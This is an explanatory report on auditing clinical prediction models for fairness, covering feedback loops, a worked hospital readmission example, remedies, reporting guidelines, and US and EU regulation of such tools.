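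The test of ChatGPT Health also found no significant effect of race, gender or access to care, according to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), though only 64 of its 960 responses concerned clear emergencies. But the odds of less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high when the case description played down the symptoms. This points to a limit of all these tests, which change a label and keep every other word the same. If people in one group tend to play down their pain, or describe it in a second language, a model that ignores race could still give them worse advice.

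### Decisions that change the next set of records

How a clinic acts on a prediction also affects the data it will use to check that prediction and train the next model. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients a year, of whom 200 have a disease, and the clinic can test 1,000 people in total. Last year's records show 120 cases in A and 80 in B, so the clinic gives A 600 tests and B 400. If it picks people at random within each group, it will find 120 cases in A and 80 in B, matching the records. The same will happen every year, with the clinic missing 80 cases in A and 120 in B. The only clue is that 20% of tests are positive in both groups, which suggests that the disease is equally common in each.

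A prediction can also come true because of the treatment decision it leads to. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with radiotherapy for advanced cancer. In a version with invented numbers, a hospital gives radiotherapy to 1,000 patients, half of whom have fast-growing tumours. Within six months, 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours die, compared with 20% of the others. A model trained on these records predicts both risks correctly.

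The hospital then decides not to give radiotherapy to patients with a predicted risk above 30%, because the treatment is tiring and seems to do them little good. But fast-growing tumours respond particularly well to radiotherapy, and without it 70% of these patients die. The last column of the table shows what would have happened if the hospital had instead given them an additional drug that halved their risk.

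| | Radiotherapy for all | None for high-risk patients | Extra drug for high-risk patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, fast-growing tumours | 200 of 500 | 350 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| Deaths, slow-growing tumours | 100 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| AUROC of the original model | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The harmful policy causes 150 more deaths, yet it raises the model's AUROC because more of the patients ranked as high-risk now die. The helpful policy prevents 100 deaths but lowers the AUROC to no better than chance. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC after deployment would keep the model under the harmful policy and withdraw it under the helpful one.

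A calibration check would show a problem, since the model predicted a 40% risk of death and 70% of the patients died. But the hospital might conclude that the model had underestimated how ill these patients were, and retrain it on the new records. The new model would predict 70% and be perfectly calibrated, and the case for withholding radiotherapy would look stronger. Patients with fast-growing tumours would no longer be getting radiotherapy, so the hospital could not discover the mistake from the new records.

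Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed the outcomes it predicts. If 40% of patients with a score of 40% died before the hospital used the model, and 40% still do, then using it has not changed the overall death rate among those patients. They conclude that such a model is useless for decisions. That is a little too strong, because if doctors used the model to spare patients a treatment that didn't work, the death rate would stay the same but the patients would still benefit.

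The harm falls unequally if the groups differ in the characteristic that the model relies on. If 70% of southern patients and 30% of northern patients had fast-growing tumours, withholding radiotherapy would cause 21 extra deaths per 100 patients in the south and 9 in the north. After retraining, the model would be calibrated for both groups, and the higher death rate in the south would seem to be due to the patients' cancers rather than the withheld radiotherapy.

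## How can a hospital check all three, and what do the rules require?

In the radiotherapy example, a harmful model was perfectly calibrated after retraining, so no single test can show that a model is safe and fair. A hospital has to check the data, the predictions, the decisions and the results for patients. It should start with the data, because errors in the recorded outcome make every later comparison unreliable.

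A hypothetical hospital on the north side of a town has a model that predicts each patient's risk of an unplanned readmission within 30 days of discharge. Nurses make home visits to the patients with the highest scores. The developers trained the model on the hospital's own records, and the hospital tests it on the previous year's patients before launch.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Patients discharged | 4,000 | 2,000 |
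| Readmitted, from the hospital's own records | 600 (15%) | 280 (14%) |
| Readmitted to any hospital | 640 (16%) | 400 (20%) |
| Average predicted risk | 15% | 14% |
| Sensitivity at a 25% threshold | 320 / 640 = 50% | 160 / 400 = 40% |
| Sensitivity if nurses can visit 600 patients | 224 / 640 = 35% | 72 / 400 = 18% |
| Decision rate if nurses can visit 600 patients | 12% | 6% |

### Who is missing, and what counts as a readmission?

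The hospital first compares its list of discharged patients with the list of patients who have a score. Some models can't score a patient without a recent blood test. If more southern patients lack one, more of them will go unscored. Sensitivity and calibration don't reveal this problem, because unscored patients are usually left out of the calculation. In this report's example, every patient has a score.

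The hospital also needs to check whether its records include every readmission. Many southern patients who fall ill again go to a nearer hospital on their side of town. To count them, the hospital needs outside data, such as insurance claims or a regional health record exchange. With those data, the southern readmission rate is 20%. In the hospital's own records it was 14%, slightly below the northern rate, because they missed 30% of southern readmissions and 6% of northern ones.

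Linked records still have gaps. Insurance claims leave out uninsured people. A patient who dies at home is never readmitted, so she looks like a success unless the hospital also checks death records. A patient who needed to come back but had no transport isn't counted as readmitted in any dataset.

### Checking the predictions in each group

The hospital can now compare predictions with the corrected outcomes. The model's average prediction is nearly right for the north but is 14% for the south, where the true rate is 20%. The model would have seemed perfectly calibrated for both if the hospital had compared predictions with its own records.

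At the developers' threshold of 25%, sensitivity is ten percentage points lower in the south. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 4 to 16 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In *KAISEN*, a test of audit methods on synthetic data, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) recommend that audits of readmission models prioritize missed cases, because a missed patient goes home without support, whereas a false alarm only wastes resources. This reasoning is weaker when places are scarce, because a false alarm can then take a visit from a patient who needs it.

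Small groups are much harder to check. Suppose 130 of the patients need an interpreter, and the model flagged eight of the 20 who were readmitted. Its sensitivity for this group is 40%, with a confidence interval from 22% to 61%. If the model's true sensitivity were 20% for this group and 50% for everyone else, the hospital would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and it would probably miss a smaller one. With five years of data, the hospital could detect a gap of about 14 percentage points, but it may have replaced the model by then.

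Roy and colleagues point out that an audit may find no disparity for three reasons: there is none, the test used the wrong features, or the group was too small. Across 15 ways of grouping patients, the size of a gap was a fairly weak predictor of how often it was statistically significant (a rank correlation of 0.56). Its size relative to the smallest gap the test could detect was a better predictor (0.78). A hospital should therefore report that smallest detectable gap with the result, and could pool data with other hospitals that use the same model.

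### Simulating the decisions

A threshold of 25% flags 1,120 patients, but the nurses can visit only 600 a year. If they start with the highest scores, the threshold in practice is about 35%. Sensitivity then falls by less than a third in the north but by more than half in the south, where the scores are too low, so few patients reach 35%. Patients will experience a gap of 17 points between north and south, though an audit at the official 25% threshold would have found a gap of ten.

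This simulation needs only past scores, the corrected outcomes and a realistic figure for capacity. It's best to process the discharges in date order, because a nurse who is free in August can't visit a patient who went home in January. The simulation assumes that staff follow the list and that patients accept the visits, and it can't show whether a visit prevents a readmission.

### Following patients after launch

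After launch, the hospital should record each patient's score, whether a nurse offered a visit, whether it took place, and any readmission or death. These records can show at which step patients from a group drop out. *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias*, a 2023 expert panel report by Chin, Afsar-Manesh and colleagues, recommends that health systems and vendors routinely compare outcomes between advantaged and marginalized groups.

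To estimate the effect of the visits, the hospital also needs data on similar patients who weren't visited. It has more flagged patients than places, so it could choose by lottery among those with similar scores and compare the patients it visited with those it didn't. Even then, the results for the south would be uncertain. If 60 of the 120 southern patients visited in a year were readmitted, the 95% confidence interval for their readmission rate would run from 41% to 59%. If the rate without visits were 60%, the visits could have cut it by anywhere from 1 to 19 percentage points.

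Automatic monitoring also has limits. Roy and colleagues tested an alarm that sounds when the gap between groups drifts. False alarms and missed changes depended much more on which patients were sampled than on the disease, so an alarm tuned on one set of patients did not work reliably on another.

### What each remedy repairs

A hospital that finds a gap needs to know its cause before choosing a remedy, but it can't rely on software to identify that cause. Roy and colleagues tested a tool designed to distinguish gaps caused by the model's inputs from gaps caused by errors in the recorded outcomes. The tool was right in all 144 cases when they specified which inputs might stand in for group membership. When they specified the wrong inputs, it missed all 48 cases in which the model was at fault, and gave no warning.

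| Remedy | What it repairs | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | Missing patients and missed outcomes | Prediction equity, if records improve for only some groups |
| New target | A score that measures the wrong thing | Data equity, if the new outcome is recorded less well for one group |
| Recalibration by group | Risks that are too high or too low for a group | Decision equity, if the outcomes used are themselves incomplete |
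| Group thresholds | Unequal sensitivity or decision rates | Equal treatment of patients at equal risk |
| More capacity | Competition for places | Little, unless the extra patients gain nothing from the care |
| Not using the model | Harm that the model causes | Decision equity, if the old way of choosing patients was worse |

The readmission model needs better data first. Recalibrating it against the hospital's own records would change nothing, because the model already matches them. Good new data can still cause problems if they are incomplete. If the hospital obtained claims from only one insurer, patients with other insurance would still have missing readmissions and would now look healthier by comparison.

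With outcomes from all hospitals, the developers could recalibrate the model by multiplying southern scores by 1.43 and northern scores by 1.07. Suppose nurses then used the same 600 places to visit 350 northern and 250 southern patients. They would reach 306 people heading for readmission instead of 296. Sensitivity would be 27% in the north and 33% in the south, reversing the earlier gap, because southern patients' actual risk is higher.

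The hospital could choose the same 600 patients by leaving the scores alone and using a threshold of 38% in the north and 29% in the south. But a doctor would then see a score of 29% for a southern patient whose true risk was 41%, and might send her home too soon. The hospital could also set group thresholds to equalize sensitivity, but it would then visit some northern patients ahead of southern patients at higher risk.

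In Roy and colleagues' tests, setting a separate threshold for each group reduced the gap in error rates in all 48 runs, whereas recalibrating by group reduced it in only 19. Thresholds adjust error rates directly, while recalibration corrects the predicted risks and may move error rates in either direction, so this result doesn't make thresholds the better remedy.

More capacity would help patients on both sides of town. With 1,120 places and the original scores, the nurses would reach 480 people heading for readmission. But the scores would still be wrong, and sensitivity would still be ten points lower in the south.

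Withdrawing a model is sometimes right, and Chin and colleagues include it among the normal stages of an algorithm's life cycle. The hospital should first ask how nurses would choose patients without the model, because an informal system may be less fair and harder to audit. If nurses would rely on doctors' referrals, the hospital can compare last year's referrals with the same outcomes.

### Guidelines for datasets, studies and hospitals

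Several sets of guidelines cover parts of this audit. STANDING Together, an international project on health datasets, published 29 recommendations in 2024. People who create a dataset should describe which groups it contains, which are missing and how it records attributes such as ethnicity. People who use it should identify groups that might be harmed and test the model's performance in them. The hospital could have asked the developers for this description before buying the model, although a well-described dataset can still be poor.

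TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of prediction models. Researchers should state whether they assessed the outcome in the same way across sociodemographic groups, and report performance with confidence intervals for key groups. A study can follow every item and still describe an unfair model. PROBAST+AI (2025) helps readers judge a study's quality and risk of bias, with questions about its participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. It also helps them judge whether the study applies to their own patients. Both tools mainly cover data and predictions, and neither replaces a test of local decisions.

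*Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)* (Kim, Hasan and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework with 37 procedures for health systems that already have an AI tool and 34 for those considering a new one. The procedures follow eight decision points, starting with the decision to adopt a tool, and each procedure lists the people and data required. Seventy-seven people from ten health systems and four partner organizations took part in the workshop used to develop the framework.

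Data scientists at Duke Health tried an early version of the framework on a model that predicts sepsis in children. They ended up repeating analyses, and they wanted to be told to "seek approval from" a named person rather than to "engage" them. A project manager who tested the next version found it demanding but manageable. Duke led the framework's development and has its own AI institute, so its experience is weak evidence of how a small hospital would cope.

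### What researchers and hospitals do in practice

Most researchers don't report the results needed for such an audit. Rountree and Lin, in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025), reviewed 45 high-impact articles on models for cardiovascular disease and Covid-19. None evaluated a fairness metric. Some used separate models for men and women, but none used separate models for different racial or ethnic groups.

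Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, found explicit analyses of equity or subgroups in 20 of 275 publications (7.3%). Only 13 (4.7%) measured effects on workflow or the process of care. Their selection favoured prospective studies, deployments, economic evaluations and reviews, so a large number of early laboratory projects can't explain the low figures.

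Hospitals' practice is harder to observe. Researchers interviewed 17 people at 13 American centres between October 2022 and January 2023 for *Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* (2024). They left questions about inequity until the end to see who would raise it unprompted. Only four of the 13 centres made bias or equity a priority in governing predictive models. When people did discuss equity, they mostly meant the training data, the inputs and performance across groups.

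One participant, whose centre was considering a model that predicts missed appointments, worried less about the model's inputs than about double-booking people who use wheelchairs or lack transport. Others worried about community hospitals that use a vendor's model as supplied because they have no staff to test it. Even one of the academic centres had only half of a statistician's time and some of two colleagues'. The interviews are nearly four years old and practice may have improved, but large academic centres are also the hospitals best equipped to do this work.

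Another obstacle is the lack of agreement on how best to assess a tool's effect on health inequities. Kim and colleagues found no consensus on this when they interviewed 89 people, including 13 experts on AI ethics and bias, before developing HEAAL.

### The American anti-discrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly all American hospitals. A 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies this to "patient care decision support tools". The definition in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the online federal code, covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions. The regulation has three parts:

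- A hospital must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of such tools.
- It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those attributes.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The first duty took effect in July 2024 and the other two on May 1, 2025. Most clinical models use age, so most fall under all three. A model that used none of the listed attributes would be subject only to the first duty, even if it worked badly for one group. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* notes that many tools used in health care fall outside the definition. Appointment scheduling software might be one of them.

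The regulation applies to decisions. It doesn't set a standard for training data or specify a measure of predictive performance, though evidence about both could matter in judging whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable.

A June notice in the Federal Register (2026) listed parts of the wider 2024 rule that a court had struck down because they extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. Section 92.210 was not among them, and the notice confirmed that the other provisions remained in force.

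In July, the Department of Health and Human Services ended liability for "disparate impact", meaning unintended discriminatory effects, under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. HHS will now treat statistical disparities only as evidence of whether discrimination was intentional. LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers, explains that the change is limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 relies on Title VI for its prohibited racial grounds and its enforcement methods, so it is less certain that the government would act against a hospital whose model unintentionally harmed patients of one race.

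The July rule may also discourage some remedies. According to LeadingAge, the rule removed a provision that let organizations give special consideration to race to reach groups they served poorly. A hospital that set a lower threshold for Black patients would now face more legal risk. Thresholds by neighbourhood don't use race directly, but a court might ask whether the hospital was using neighbourhood as a substitute for race.

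### Transparency rules for health record software

ONC (2024), the federal office for health information technology, issued a separate American rule for companies that make health record software, as part of a package called HTI-1. To have their software certified, developers that supply predictive models must let users see details such as the training data, whether race is an input, and how the developer assessed validity and fairness. HHS (2023) estimated that certified software supports care at more than 96% of American hospitals.

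This rule only requires developers to disclose information about a model's data and predictions. Developers don't have to meet any level of performance, and hospitals don't have to act on what they read.

The government has since moved to weaken it. In December 2025, it proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would have removed this set of details, called the "model card", and related duties to manage risk. The law firm Reed Smith reports that officials cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The final rule of October 2026 was narrower overall. The proposal would have removed 34 certification criteria. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the final rule removed 14 and revised seven.

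The final HHS rule to ease health IT certification requirements kept most of the proposal's core aims (Landi, 2026), so a hospital shouldn't count on federal certification to provide a model card. It can require one in its vendor contract, including results by group and the number of cases behind each result.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 (Regulation 2024/1689) sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need outside certification and systems that sort emergency patients by urgency. A readmission model sold to guide patients' care would probably count as such a device.

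The Act covers all three levels but is most specific about data. Developers must use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and must examine them for bias. For predictions, developers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and, where appropriate, tell users how the system performs for specific groups. The Act addresses decisions mainly through the hospital's duties to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. Before using certain high-risk systems, including those for emergency triage, public hospitals must also assess the effect on fundamental rights.

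Under the Act's original text, these duties apply from August 2, 2026 to listed uses such as emergency triage, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest, respectively. On either timetable, the duties for medical devices do not yet apply in December 2026. When they do, a hospital will have to monitor a high-risk readmission model, but the Act won't require the hospital to visit equal shares of northern and southern patients or to benefit both groups equally.
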